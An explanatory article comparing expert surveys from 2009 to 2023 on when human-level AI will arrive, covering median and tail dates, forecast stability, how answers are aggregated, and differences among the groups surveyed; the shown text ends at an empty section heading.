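# Did Early and Later Expert Surveys Agree on When Human-Level AI Would Arrive?

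## The surveys before and after 2016 and the claim that they agree

Surveys of AI timelines ask researchers when they think machines will match people across most or all kinds of work. Some aspects of AI progress are hard to measure, so asking the people who build the technology is one way to estimate a date. The AI researcher Donald Michie ran the earliest of these surveys in 1972, among 67 British and American computer scientists. *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), a running list kept by the research group AI Impacts, includes 20 surveys.

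Human-level AI goes by several names. The most common is high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), though some researchers use the same abbreviation for "human-level machine intelligence". Definitions also vary, from a machine that can carry out most human professions about as well as a typical person to machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

In a handful of small surveys between 2009 and 2013, all but one with fewer than 50 respondents, the date given for a 50% chance of human-level AI fell between 2035 and 2050. From 2016 on, research teams surveyed hundreds, and later thousands, of authors at the main machine-learning conferences. In those larger surveys, the date was near 2060 in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and was 2047 in 2023. Researchers who have compared the dates disagree on whether they show stability or a shift.

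### What a timeline survey asks

A typical questionnaire opens with a definition of HLMI and an assumption, usually that science will continue without major disruption. In the fixed-probabilities format, respondents give the dates, as calendar years or years from now, by which they see a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years format, they give the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Either way, the answers are three points on a curve, F(t), the probability that HLMI exists by year t. The curve can never fall as t increases, and the 50% date is the year in which F(t) reaches 0.5.

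Someone who answers "2040" to the 50% question therefore thinks HLMI is as likely to arrive by 2040 as to arrive later or never, which is different from predicting that it will arrive in 2040. The best-known early survey, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), reported 2022, 2040 and 2075 as the dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance across all respondents. Read as one person's forecast, those dates put a 40% chance on arrival in the 18 years from 2022 to 2040, or about two percentage points a year, and another 40% on the next 35 years, or about one point a year. The same imaginary forecaster gave a 90% chance that 2022 would pass without HLMI.

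Researchers calculate a group's median date in two ways. Some sort the respondents' 50% years and take the middle one, which gives a raw median. Others fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, combine the curves into one group forecast, and take the year in which that forecast reaches 50%. Averaging the years directly would give a much later date, because some answers lie centuries ahead. Five people who answer 2030, 2040, 2050, 2090 and 2300 have a median of 2050 and an average of 2102. Müller and Bostrom's form accepted any year up to 5000, and their results had a median of 2040 and a mean of 2081.

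The median also doesn't show how much experts disagree. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, found that their experts strongly disagreed about timing.

### The surveys and their dates

In the earliest study in this comparison, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel questioned 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with general rather than narrow abilities. They asked about four milestones. Later comparisons normally use the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to pass for a person. The questionnaire did not directly ask for the date by which participants saw a 50% chance of reaching each milestone. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) explains that the 50% date comes from their "best guess" answers, and that at least one participant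 seems to have understood the phrase differently.

Two more informal efforts followed. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom collected 35 paper forms at the Winter Intelligence conference of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in January 2011, a response rate of about 41%. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* reports that Alexander Kruel interviewed 37 experts in 2011 and probably 2012, and that only 20 of them gave full numerical answers. The medians are therefore based on those 20.

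The Müller–Bostrom survey was larger and more deliberate. Between November 2012 and spring 2013, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom invited 549 people from four groups:

- participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (PT-AI)
- participants in two Oxford conferences on AGI and its impacts in December 2012 (AGI)
- members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN)
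- the 100 most-cited living authors in AI (TOP100)

Müller and Bostrom received 170 responses, a 31% response rate. They coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) to avoid associating the questionnaire with a particular camp, and defined it by what a machine can do. Before asking for dates, they had respondents pick the research approaches most likely to contribute, so that people would think about what HLMI involves. The timing question used fixed probabilities and included a "never" box. Seven respondents ticked "never" for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance, and Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages. They worded their questions to allow comparison with earlier surveys, and warned that they aimed to gauge opinion, not to produce well-founded predictions.

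The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) was larger than earlier surveys. Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first round with three collaborators (AI Impacts, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2016). They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML, and 352 responded. Some respondents answered fixed-probabilities questions and others answered fixed-years questions. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017) then averaged everyone's fitted curves into a mean-of-curves forecast, which gave a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years and 50% within 45.

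AI Impacts repeated the survey twice. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report a 2022 round at the same two conferences with 738 participants, and a 2023 round across six publication venues with 2,778. All three rounds used the same definition of HLMI. In each round, a separate set of respondents estimated when full automation of labor (FAOL) would arrive, meaning when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their estimates were more than sixty years later than those for HLMI, although the two events sound nearly identical.

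Three other teams surveyed researchers between the first two ESPAI rounds. In 2017, Toby Walsh asked AI experts, robotics experts and readers of online news an HLMI question. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed attendees of three AI conferences in summer 2018 and received 164 complete responses. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, mostly in autumn 2019. Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe worked on both that survey and ESPAI 2016, which helps explain why the two are similar.

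| Survey | Asked | Respondents | Kind of respondent | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 (Turing test) | Mar 2009 | 21 | AGI conference | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Winter Intelligence | Jan 2011 | 35 | Machine intelligence conference | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel interviews | 2011–12 | 20 of 37 | AI and related experts | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |
| Müller–Bostrom: PT-AI | Nov 2012 | 43 | Philosophy and theory of AI conference | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
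| Müller–Bostrom: AGI | Dec 2012 | 72 | AGI conferences | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Müller–Bostrom: EETN | Apr 2013 | 26 | Greek AI researchers | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Müller–Bostrom: TOP100 | May 2013 | 29 | Most-cited AI authors | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| ESPAI 2016 | May–Jun 2016 | 352 | NIPS and ICML authors | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| Walsh: AI | 2017 | 200 | AI experts | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Walsh: robotics | 2017 | 101 | Robotics experts | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
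| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | Summer 2018 | 164 | Attendees of three AI conferences | 2046 | 2074 | 2117 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Autumn 2019 | 289 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| ESPAI 2022 | Jun–Aug 2022 | 461 of 738 | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| ESPAI 2023 | Oct 2023 | 1,714 of 2,778 | Authors at six AI venues | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The rows up to 2013 show raw medians. The ESPAI rows show forecasts from the mean of fitted curves. Gruetzemacher and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also fitted curves but combined them by taking medians. An entry such as "20 of 37" means that 20 of the 37 participants answered the timing question.

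Most people who compare these surveys start from AI Impacts' list, which needs some corrections. For the TOP100 group, it gives the dates for all four Müller–Bostrom groups pooled (2022, 2040 and 2075) instead of the group's own dates in the paper (2024, 2050 and 2070). The same error appears in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*, a set of online discussion notes on Bostrom's book. The ten-year difference between 2040 and 2050 is important because the TOP100 group, who mostly do technical AI work, are among the early respondents most like those of the later surveys. AI Impacts also lists ESPAI 2016 under 2015, and gives 2039, 2059 and 2119 for the 2019 survey, where Zhang and colleagues report 2034, 2060 and 2107.

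Some entries have weaker support. The 90% dates for ESPAI 2022 and 2023, and Walsh's 10% and 90% dates, come from AI Impacts' list alone. Walsh's 50% dates are better supported because Grace and colleagues also give 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the two figures in the opposite order. The dates in the Gruetzemacher row depend on which of five scenarios is used. The row uses the most demanding, a single system able to do 99% of the tasks that people are paid to do, and converts that team's group forecast of roughly 28, 56 and 99 years into calendar dates. Using the raw medians for the same scenario, which were 30, 50 and 100 years, would move the 50% date from 2074 to 2068.

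The same set of answers can yield several dates. Grace and colleagues reported a figure of 45 years, which gives 2061 when counted from 2016, but elsewhere in the same paper they give their respondents' date as 2057. Zhang and colleagues re-analysed the 2016 answers with their own method and got 2032, 2058 and 2106. Differences of three or four years between surveys are therefore no larger than those analysts produce from a single survey.

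The gap between the two periods is larger than that. The seven 50% dates from before 2016 range from 2035 to 2050, with a median of 2048. The seven from 2016 onwards range from 2047 to 2074, with a median of 2061, 13 years later. Only the 2023 figure falls within the earlier range. ESPAI's 10% dates of 2025, 2029 and 2027 are similar to those in the early surveys, but the later surveys' 90% dates all fall after 2100. Before 2016, only the Winter Intelligence respondents gave a 90% date that late.

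### How researchers have read the dates

Claims that the surveys agree are older than the large surveys. Goertzel and colleagues compared AGI-09 with two previous polls and concluded that all three broadly agreed on human-level AI around the middle of the century. One of the previous polls was a vote at AI@50, a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College. According to counts that Müller and Bostrom later obtained, 123 people voted on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Fifty chose "more than 50 years", 50 chose "never", and only 23, or 19%, expected it by 2056. That result seems to agree with a median of 2040 only if agreement means that a fair number of people in each poll found mid-century plausible.

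Sandberg and Bostrom were more cautious, calling their 2011 results compatible with other surveys but somewhat more pessimistic. Their dates were ten years later than AGI-09's at the 50% mark and 75 years later at the 90% mark. An announcement of the results, reproduced in the forum post *Sandberg, A. and Bostrom, N. (2011): Machine Intelligence Survey*, suggests that the surveys gave similar results because people who answer them "seem to have a fairly similar mental model". If so, several surveys of like-minded people would carry less weight than the same number of independent ones.

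These early comparisons also left out or passed over surveys that gave later dates. AI Impacts lists a 2005 survey by Bainbridge of 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, whose median prediction was 2085. Michie's respondents in 1972 gave a median of about 50 years, or 2022. Neither study asked for probabilities, so their answers may not mean the same thing as a 50% date. The familiar range of 2035 to 2050 therefore comes from surveys conducted within about four years, not from all the surveys before 2016.

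Zhang and colleagues made the most explicit claim of agreement after 2016. They applied one method to both sets of answers and found that the 50% date had moved from 2058 in 2016 to 2060 in 2019. The difference between the two forecasts was not statistically significant, and they took this as evidence of stability. ESPAI's later results extend the pattern by three years, since Grace and colleagues report that the date moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, between 2016 and 2022. The finding is reasonably solid for authors at the same two conferences over a few years.

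The claim of stability compares 2016 with 2019 and does not cover earlier surveys. In their literature review, which covers 19 surveys, Zhang and colleagues write that most group forecasts fall between 2035 and 2050, but that forecasts have shifted later since 2016, with most between 2040 and 2070. The two statements are consistent because they compare different periods, but a reader who remembers only the word "stability" could easily apply it to the whole series.

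AI Impacts also saw a shift. In an older version of its list, it reported 50% dates between 2035 and 2050 from seven surveys and named ESPAI 2016 as the exception. By its account, the 2016 questions that closely resembled earlier ones produced dates of 2056 or later, and the question about automating occupations produced dates of 2106 or later. The updated list gives a single range, 2035 to 2074, which is accurate but makes the change harder to see.

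How much the shift means depends on how similar the questions were. AI Impacts describes them as very similar. Grace and colleagues, who ran the 2016 survey, point out that their definition of HLMI was more demanding than earlier ones, so earlier surveys should have produced earlier dates, other things being equal. On that view, researchers in 2016 could have named a later year than those in 2012 while holding much the same expectations. Two surveys could also produce the same year despite different expectations, if the group given the more demanding definition was also more optimistic.

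The claim of agreement therefore has to be tested in three stages. The first is to check whether the median dates from before and after 2016 are close, by a standard chosen without regard to the result. The second is to check whether they are still close when similar people answer similar questions and analysts combine the answers in a similar way. If some closeness remains, the third is to ask whether it reflects coincidence, evidence that all the respondents shared, or anchoring, in which respondents give answers close to a number they already had in mind or saw on the page.

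## What it would mean for the forecasts to be stable

Two surveys from different years can agree in several senses. Forecasts have date stability if both sets of respondents name roughly the same calendar year for a 50% chance of HLMI, and distance stability if they name roughly the same number of years from the time of asking. For example, if researchers surveyed in 2015 said 2050, those surveyed in 2025 would say 2050 under date stability and 2060 under distance stability. Stability of the whole distribution is stricter, because the 10% and 90% dates and all those between them would also have to stay the same.

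Distance is the median date minus the year of the survey, so the change in distance between two surveys is the change in the median date minus the number of years between them. Over two or three years, the date and the distance can easily both stay roughly the same, but over a few decades at least one of them has to change substantially.

"Roughly" here means within five years. The 2016 answers alone give 50% dates from 2056 to 2061, depending on the method. The 2056 date is based on the raw median of 40 years that AI Impacts reports. A five-year allowance covers that spread, and it doesn't depend on how well different surveys agree. With that allowance, surveys conducted more than ten years apart can't pass both tests.

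### Dates and distances from 2013 to 2023

The TOP100 group is the best starting point because its members resemble the later respondents. Its figure is a raw median, while the other four figures are combined forecasts.

| Survey | Median date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| TOP100, 2013 | 2050 | 37 |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| NeurIPS and ICML authors, 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| ESPAI 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
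| ESPAI 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

Subtracting the survey year from the forecast date can give a forecast length that is off by a year. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) rounds 36.6 years to 37 and converts that to 2059. Grace and colleagues also give 37 years for the 2022 survey but print the date as 2060, which is 38 years after 2022.

The verdict on stability depends on which two surveys are compared:

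| Stretch | Change in date | Change in distance | Stable in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 to 2016 | 11 years later | 8 years longer | Neither |
| 2016 to 2019 | 1 year earlier | 4 years shorter | Both |
| 2019 to 2022 | None | 3 years shorter | Both |
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | 7 years shorter | Date only |
| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 14 years shorter | Neither |
| 2013 to 2022 | 10 years later | 1 year longer | Distance only |
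| 2013 to 2023 | 3 years earlier | 13 years shorter | Date only |

The best evidence that the forecast date was stable comes from 2016 to 2022, when the same organisation gave the same definition to authors at the same two conferences. But the people who ran the survey have described even this result in two ways. In *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) wrote that the timeline had become about eight years shorter, down from 45 years to 37. In the later paper, Grace and colleagues wrote that the expected date had moved only one year earlier. Both descriptions are correct. Six of the eight years had passed between the surveys, and the other two are the difference between 2061 and 2059. That difference became one year when the later paper gave the second date as 2060.

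Zhang and colleagues based their claim of stability on surveys only three years apart. The forecast date moved two years, from 2058 to 2060, while the time remaining fell by one year, from 42 to 41. This rules out a large change in opinion over those three years, but the gap is too short to show whether researchers were holding to a particular year or to a fixed number of years away.

Part of the jump between 2013 and 2016 comes from how the 2016 forecast was calculated. If we use the raw median of 40 years for 2016 instead of the combined forecast, the predicted date changes by six years between the two surveys, and the distance from survey to predicted date changes by three. The forecasts would then pass the distance test for this period and narrowly fail the date test.

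No such choice makes the forecasts stable between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities, Grace and colleagues found that the average time to a 50% chance, after trimming the extreme answers, fell by 12.5 years, with a confidence interval of 7.6 to 17.4. The combined forecast fell by about 12 years under both forms of the question, from 29 years to 17 for people who gave years and from 46 to 34 for people who gave probabilities.

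The last two rows of the table show that the choice of endpoints can easily mislead. The 2013 and 2022 respondents put HLMI almost equally far away, though their dates differ by ten years. The 2013 and 2023 respondents named nearly the same date, though it was 37 years off for the first group and 24 for the second. Between those two surveys, the date moved 11 years later and then came back, so someone who knew only the 2013 and 2023 figures might wrongly conclude that expert opinion had held steady for a decade.

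Across all fourteen rows of the survey table above, the typical forecast put HLMI 36 years away in surveys before 2016 and 44 years away in later ones. The later respondents therefore expected a longer wait as well as a later date, although the difference in waits is eight years, compared with 13 for the dates.

Forecasts can also be stable on one question but not on a similar one. The HLMI date barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but the 50% date for FAOL went from 2138 to 2164, then fell to 2116 in 2023. The FAOL samples were small in the first two rounds (97 and 202 answers), so some of that movement may be noise.

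### How a forecast should change when nothing happens

Whether stability is a good sign or a bad one depends on what a consistent forecaster would have done. Suppose the forecaster's curve is F(t), the probability of HLMI by year t, and year s arrives without it. The probability that the forecaster had placed on the years up to s is now gone, and the rest has to be scaled up to fill its place. The new median date, m, is the year at which the old curve gets halfway from F(s) to 1:

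F(m) = (1 + F(s)) / 2

The right-hand side is never less than one half, so m is never earlier than the old median. If time passes uneventfully, the median date should therefore stay the same or move later, by an amount that depends on the shape of the curve.

Suppose a forecaster thinks HLMI depends on a breakthrough that has the same chance of happening each year until it happens. If the median is 35 years away, the yearly chance p satisfies (1 − p)^35 = 1/2, so p is about 2%. After ten years without the breakthrough, the chance is still 2% a year, so the median is still 35 years away. A forecaster who said 2050 in 2015 should therefore say 2060 in 2025 and 2070 in 2035. These forecasts are consistent and have perfect distance stability, even though the predicted date gets a year later every year.

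Someone who thinks HLMI depends on slow accumulation, such as the growth of computing power, might forecast it using a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of 15 years. That curve puts only about 3% of the probability before 2022. If 2022 arrives without HLMI, the new median is the point where the old curve reaches 51.5%, about seven months after the old median, so the expected wait has shrunk by almost as many years as have passed. The median moves further as the expected date gets closer. If 2040 arrives without HLMI, it moves to about 2055, and if 2050 does, to about 2060.

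If a forecaster thinks the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving falls over time, each year that passes without it should move their predicted date later by more than a year. Someone might think this if they expect current methods either to succeed soon or to stall.

Either kind of stability can therefore be rational. The first forecaster should report a constant distance and the second a nearly constant date, so a constant distance alone doesn't support the old complaint that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

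If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the same rule gives a baseline for the real surveys. The ESPAI 2016 forecast put a 10% chance on HLMI by 2025 and 50% by 2061. If the probability rose in a straight line from zero in 2016 to 10% in 2025, it reached about 6.7% by 2022. The new median would then be the year in which the old curve reached 53.3%, or about 2064. Respondents in 2022 said 2060, about four years earlier than the passage of time alone would have produced. That difference is within the five-year allowance, so it is weak evidence that researchers had become more optimistic, but it shows that the median date can stay almost the same even when opinions change.

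The passage of time explains little or none of the change in the two periods that fail both tests. Between 2013 and 2016, it would have moved the date by three years under a constant yearly chance and by almost nothing under the bell curve, but the table shows a move of 11 years. The rest must come from different respondents, a different definition, a different way of combining answers, or a real change in expectations. Between 2022 and 2023, the date moved earlier, which the passage of time alone cannot cause. Either researchers learned something in those months that made HLMI seem closer, or the survey changed in a way that affected the date.

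### The 10% and 90% dates

Two groups can give the same median date for human-level AI but disagree widely about how likely it is to arrive much earlier or later. Before 2016, the dates by which respondents gave it a 10% chance of arriving ran from 2020 to 2028, with a middle value of 2023. From 2016 onwards, they ran from 2025 to 2046, with a middle value of 2033. Most of this shift comes from surveys run by teams other than ESPAI's. AI Impacts writes in its summary that the 10% dates after 2016 fall in the 2030s apart from one in 2046, but its own table has 2029 for ESPAI 2022 and 2027 for ESPAI 2023.

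Within ESPAI, the 10% and 50% dates moved in opposite directions. From 2016 to 2022, the median date became one year earlier, while the 10% date became four years later, moving from 2025 to 2029. The baseline calculation predicts most of this. If a forecaster's old curve gave a 6.7% chance of arrival by 2022, ruling out those years means the new curve reaches 10% when the old one reaches about 16%, around 2030. Even in 2023, when the median date was 14 years earlier than in 2016, the 10% date was two years later.

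The 90% dates changed the most. Their middle value was 2075 in surveys before 2016 and 2117 in surveys from 2016 onwards, a shift of 42 years, compared with 13 years for the median date and ten for the 10% date. AI Impacts' list has no 90% date for ESPAI 2016, so the 2117 figure is calculated using a date of 2116, based on the raw median of 100 years that AI Impacts reports elsewhere for that survey.

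The contrast is sharpest in ESPAI 2023. Its median date of 2047 is three years earlier than the TOP100 group's, but its 90% date is 2186, while the TOP100 group's is 2070. Part of the gap in the 90% dates comes from the mean-of-curves method, which lets the most sceptical respondents push the date much later. If 9% of a group give HLMI no chance of ever arriving, the average probability can't reach 90% until everyone else averages about 99%.

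The 2016 raw medians allow a fairer comparison with those of Müller and Bostrom, which came from the same form of question.

| Raw medians | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOP100, 2013 | 2024 (11 years) | 2050 (37) | 2070 (57) |
| ESPAI 2016 | 2031 (15 years) | 2056 (40) | 2116 (100) |

The two groups' dates are within four years of each other at 10% and 50% but 43 years apart at 90%, so the forecasts could be considered the same at the median but quite different in the tail. The TOP100 medians imply a 10% chance that HLMI will still not exist in 2070. The 2016 medians imply a chance of about a third, if the yearly chance of HLMI arriving is constant between the 50% and 90% dates.

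Some of the difference may come from how the two teams treated people who answered "never". Müller and Bostrom left those answers out, while Grace and colleagues, in the 2023 round, kept them and entered them as 100 million years. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 28 people answered "never" at the 90% level. Counting those answers as later than any date would have moved the median from halfway to about 60% of the way through the numerical answers, which would probably have made the 90% date later. Only seven people answered "never" at the 50% level, too few to change the median date much.

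Zhang and colleagues are the only team to have tested whole forecast curves against each other. They measured the gap between the 2016 and 2019 forecasts with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the largest vertical distance between two curves, and the Wasserstein metric, which is in effect the area between them. They asked how often gaps as large would appear if respondents had been assigned to the two years at random, and found no significant difference. The 10%, 50% and 90% dates from their method each differ by at most two years between the two surveys.

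This is the best evidence of stability across a whole distribution, but the tests covered only 2019 to 2080, which leaves out both 90% dates. The fitted curves also assume that HLMI will arrive eventually, so Zhang and colleagues advise care in reading the far tails. Individuals can also change their forecasts while the group forecast stays steady. The forecast from the 49 people who answered in both years moved from 2062 to 2076, though the change was not statistically significant in such a small group.

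The longer tail also changes how a consistent forecaster should revise the forecast over time. If the TOP100 medians are read as one person's forecast, they imply that the yearly chance of human-level AI arriving, if it hasn't already, is about 1% until 2024, 2% from then until 2050 and 8% from 2050 to 2070, a steep rise that resembles the bell curve. The 2016 medians imply a chance of about 0.7% a year until 2031, and then a nearly constant 2.3% to 2.6%. If human-level AI still hasn't arrived ten years after the 10% date, the median date should move later by about three years on the TOP100 curve and by almost nine on the 2016 curve. The two groups' medians were only six years apart, but the gap should therefore grow as time passes, even if both groups see the same evidence and respond to it correctly.

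## Who was asked

The surveys before 2016 mostly questioned different kinds of people from the later ones, and a change of respondents can move a median even if nobody's opinion has changed. The respondents belong to four broad kinds:

- people trying to build general AI, such as the participants of AGI-09 and the AGI group in the Müller–Bostrom survey
- technical AI researchers, such as the EETN and TOP100 groups
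- theorists and philosophers, who made up most of the PT-AI group
- authors at machine-learning conferences, whom the ESPAI team and Zhang and colleagues surveyed

### What each kind of respondent might know

People who work on general AI have probably thought hardest about what such a system would need, and they may notice progress before others do. They also have reasons unrelated to knowledge to name early dates. *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) discusses selection and the planning fallacy, which is people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Selection would make the group's dates early even if all its members were reasonable and well informed, because a researcher who thinks human-level AI is close is more likely to join the field than one who thinks it is a century away.

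Selection should affect other AI researchers too, though less strongly. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* explains that a forecast depends partly on knowledge of AI and partly on general optimism, and that optimists are more likely to enter AI. Technical researchers know how hard it is to make systems work, but they also chose AI as a career.

Theorists and philosophers may know more about what intelligence involves and about past predictions that failed, but less about current systems. Müller and Bostrom describe the PT-AI participants as often critical of claims that AI will progress easily, which would tend to make their dates later. Machine-learning authors know the methods behind recent progress best, but their choice of field might make them optimistic about those methods, and few specialize in forecasting. In 2016, only 8% of those Grace and colleagues asked had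 thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive.

Some evidence on the size of these differences comes from outside the surveys. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* takes public predictions that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute collected and sorts them by the predictor's field. For predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 among AGI researchers and 2051 among other AI researchers. About 85% of the AGI researchers gave an earlier date than the median AI researcher, according to Grace. The samples are small, with 13 predictions from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, and the sorting was quick and partly a matter of judgement.

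AI Impacts treats the gap of about two decades as a rough upper limit on the selection bias between the two groups, because expertise may explain some of the gap. Grace tried to distinguish the explanations by the shape of the groups' curves, but found that they would all produce similar curves. The direction of the difference is therefore much better established than its cause.

### The groups in the Müller–Bostrom survey

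The Müller–Bostrom survey is the only early one with separate results for three of the four kinds of respondent.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Response rate | Share of replies | Median date (raw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | 42% | 2040 |
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | 25% | 2048 |
| EETN | About 250 | 26 | 10% | 15% | 2050 |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | 17% | 2050 |
| All | 549 | 170 | 31% | 100% | 2040 |

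The AGI group made up 20% of the people invited but 42% of the replies. Its members had just attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and they heard about the survey there. If every group had replied at the overall rate of 31%, the AGI group would have supplied about 34 replies instead of 72. The 170 replies may have come from slightly fewer than 170 people, because a reply from someone in two groups counted once in each.

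The median of a pooled sample always falls between the lowest and highest medians of its groups. Any mix of these four groups would therefore have given a date between 2040 and 2050. Without the AGI group, the date would have been between 2048 and 2050. The mix can account for at most ten of the roughly twenty years between the pooled date of 2040 and the later surveys' dates near 2060.

The AGI and TOP100 groups disagreed much more on other questions than on dates. Whole brain emulation, copying a brain's workings in software, was among the research approaches that 46% of the AGI group picked as most likely to lead to HLMI, but nobody in the TOP100 group picked it. The AGI group's median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI was 90%, compared with 50% for the TOP100 group.

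Chance could also explain part of the ten-year gap between the groups' dates. With 29 answers ranked from earliest to latest, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from roughly the ninth to the 21st. That range is wide because individual answers in this field lie decades apart.

The TOP100 group is the fairest match for conference authors, with EETN as a check, because both groups consist of AI researchers who publish. Most AGI participants also did technical work, but they had committed themselves to general AI, which few conference authors have done. Most of the PT-AI group did no technical work.

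Members of the TOP100 group are senior and famous, while many conference authors are at the start of their careers. This difference probably has little effect on the dates they gave, since neither seniority nor citation count predicted HLMI forecasts when Grace and colleagues tested them in 2016. EETN members are closer to ordinary researchers, but they come from one national association and only about one in ten replied. Both groups gave 2050, so the choice between them doesn't affect the comparison.

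### Etzioni's objection

In September 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the people who should really know about AI were not worried about superintelligence. He objected to Bostrom's reliance on the early surveys and offered his own one-question poll, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) had sent that March to 193 of its fellows, researchers recognized for long records of important work. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that the fellows were asked when "we will achieve Superintelligence", using Bostrom's definition of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

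Eighty fellows replied, a response rate of 41%. None chose "in the next 10 years", 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

Allan Dafoe of the ESPAI 2016 team and the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Müller and Bostrom had in fact surveyed the most-cited AI researchers. They also argued that the two sets of results were consistent, because more than half of the earlier respondents had put even a 50% chance of human-level AI more than 25 years away, and most people would then naturally put superintelligence beyond 25 years too. Russell had chosen "more than 25 years" himself and objected to Etzioni's reading of that answer as a lack of concern. Etzioni responded that November, defending the poll as unique data and saying that he and his critics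 still differed on many details.

The reply is right about dates. Twenty-five years from March 2016 is 2041, and a fellow who expected superintelligence in 2045 would have ticked the same box as one who expected it in 2300. The poll is therefore compatible with a median of 2050, 2060 or much later. The clearest sign of greater scepticism among the fellows is that 25% answered "never". In the Müller–Bostrom survey, only 16.5% ticked "never" even for a 90% chance of HLMI. However, the percentages are not directly comparable, because superintelligence is more demanding than HLMI and Etzioni's question didn't mention probability.

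Etzioni's objection about representation is fair for the pooled result, since only 29 of the 170 replies came from the TOP100 group of most-cited authors. It does not apply to that group's own answers.

### Walsh's comparison of experts and non-experts

Toby Walsh had a similar suspicion about the AGI group and tested it with a larger survey in January and February 2017. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, predicted that AI and robotics experts who did not focus on general AI would be more cautious. He used Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and questioned three groups:

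- 200 authors from two AI conferences, AAAI in 2015 and IJCAI in 2011
- 101 robotics experts, who were either fellows of a professional engineering society or authors at a 2016 robotics conference
- 548 readers of an article on *The Conversation*, a news site written by academics

The median dates for a 50% chance of human-level AI were 2061 for the AI experts, 2065 for the robotics experts and 2039 for the non-expert readers. Walsh noted that Müller and Bostrom's respondents, whose pooled date was 2040, were closest to his non-experts. If we use the TOP100 date of 2050 instead, the early technical researchers fall halfway between the non-experts and the AI experts.

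The dates are approximate because respondents could choose only 2025, 2030, 2040, 2050, 2075, 2100, "after 2100" or "never". Walsh calculated the 2061 date by interpolating between the share of respondents who chose 2050 or earlier and the share who chose 2075 or earlier. The median AI expert chose 2075, and the median reader chose 2040. The experts' 90% dates, 2109 and 2118, are even less reliable because they fall after the last year on the list.

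The order of the questions may also have affected the answers. Before reaching the HLMI question, Walsh's respondents judged whether each of 70 occupations was at risk of automation in the next two decades. In ESPAI 2016, AI Impacts found that people who were asked about specific occupations and then all occupations put a 50% chance 90 years away, while people who were asked directly about HLMI put it 40 years away. The final questions differed too, so order may explain only some of that gap. But if thinking about particular jobs makes people more cautious, Walsh's experts may have given later dates than they would have in Müller and Bostrom's survey.

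Walsh's readers don't represent the general public, because they had chosen to open an article about an AI program beating top poker players, and 85% of them had a degree. Who they were matters more than question order, which can't easily explain the difference between them and the experts because both groups answered the same questions in the same order. Walsh also gives no response rate for the experts, and he stopped sending out robotics questionnaires once he had at least 100 replies.

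Grace and colleagues took Walsh's results as a sign that the date from their 2016 survey, 2057, would hold for experts outside machine learning, because Walsh's dates of 2061 and 2065 were close to it. Walsh's survey supports that to some extent. But the answer options on either side of 2061 were 25 years apart, so agreement to within a few years is partly luck.

### Where researchers studied

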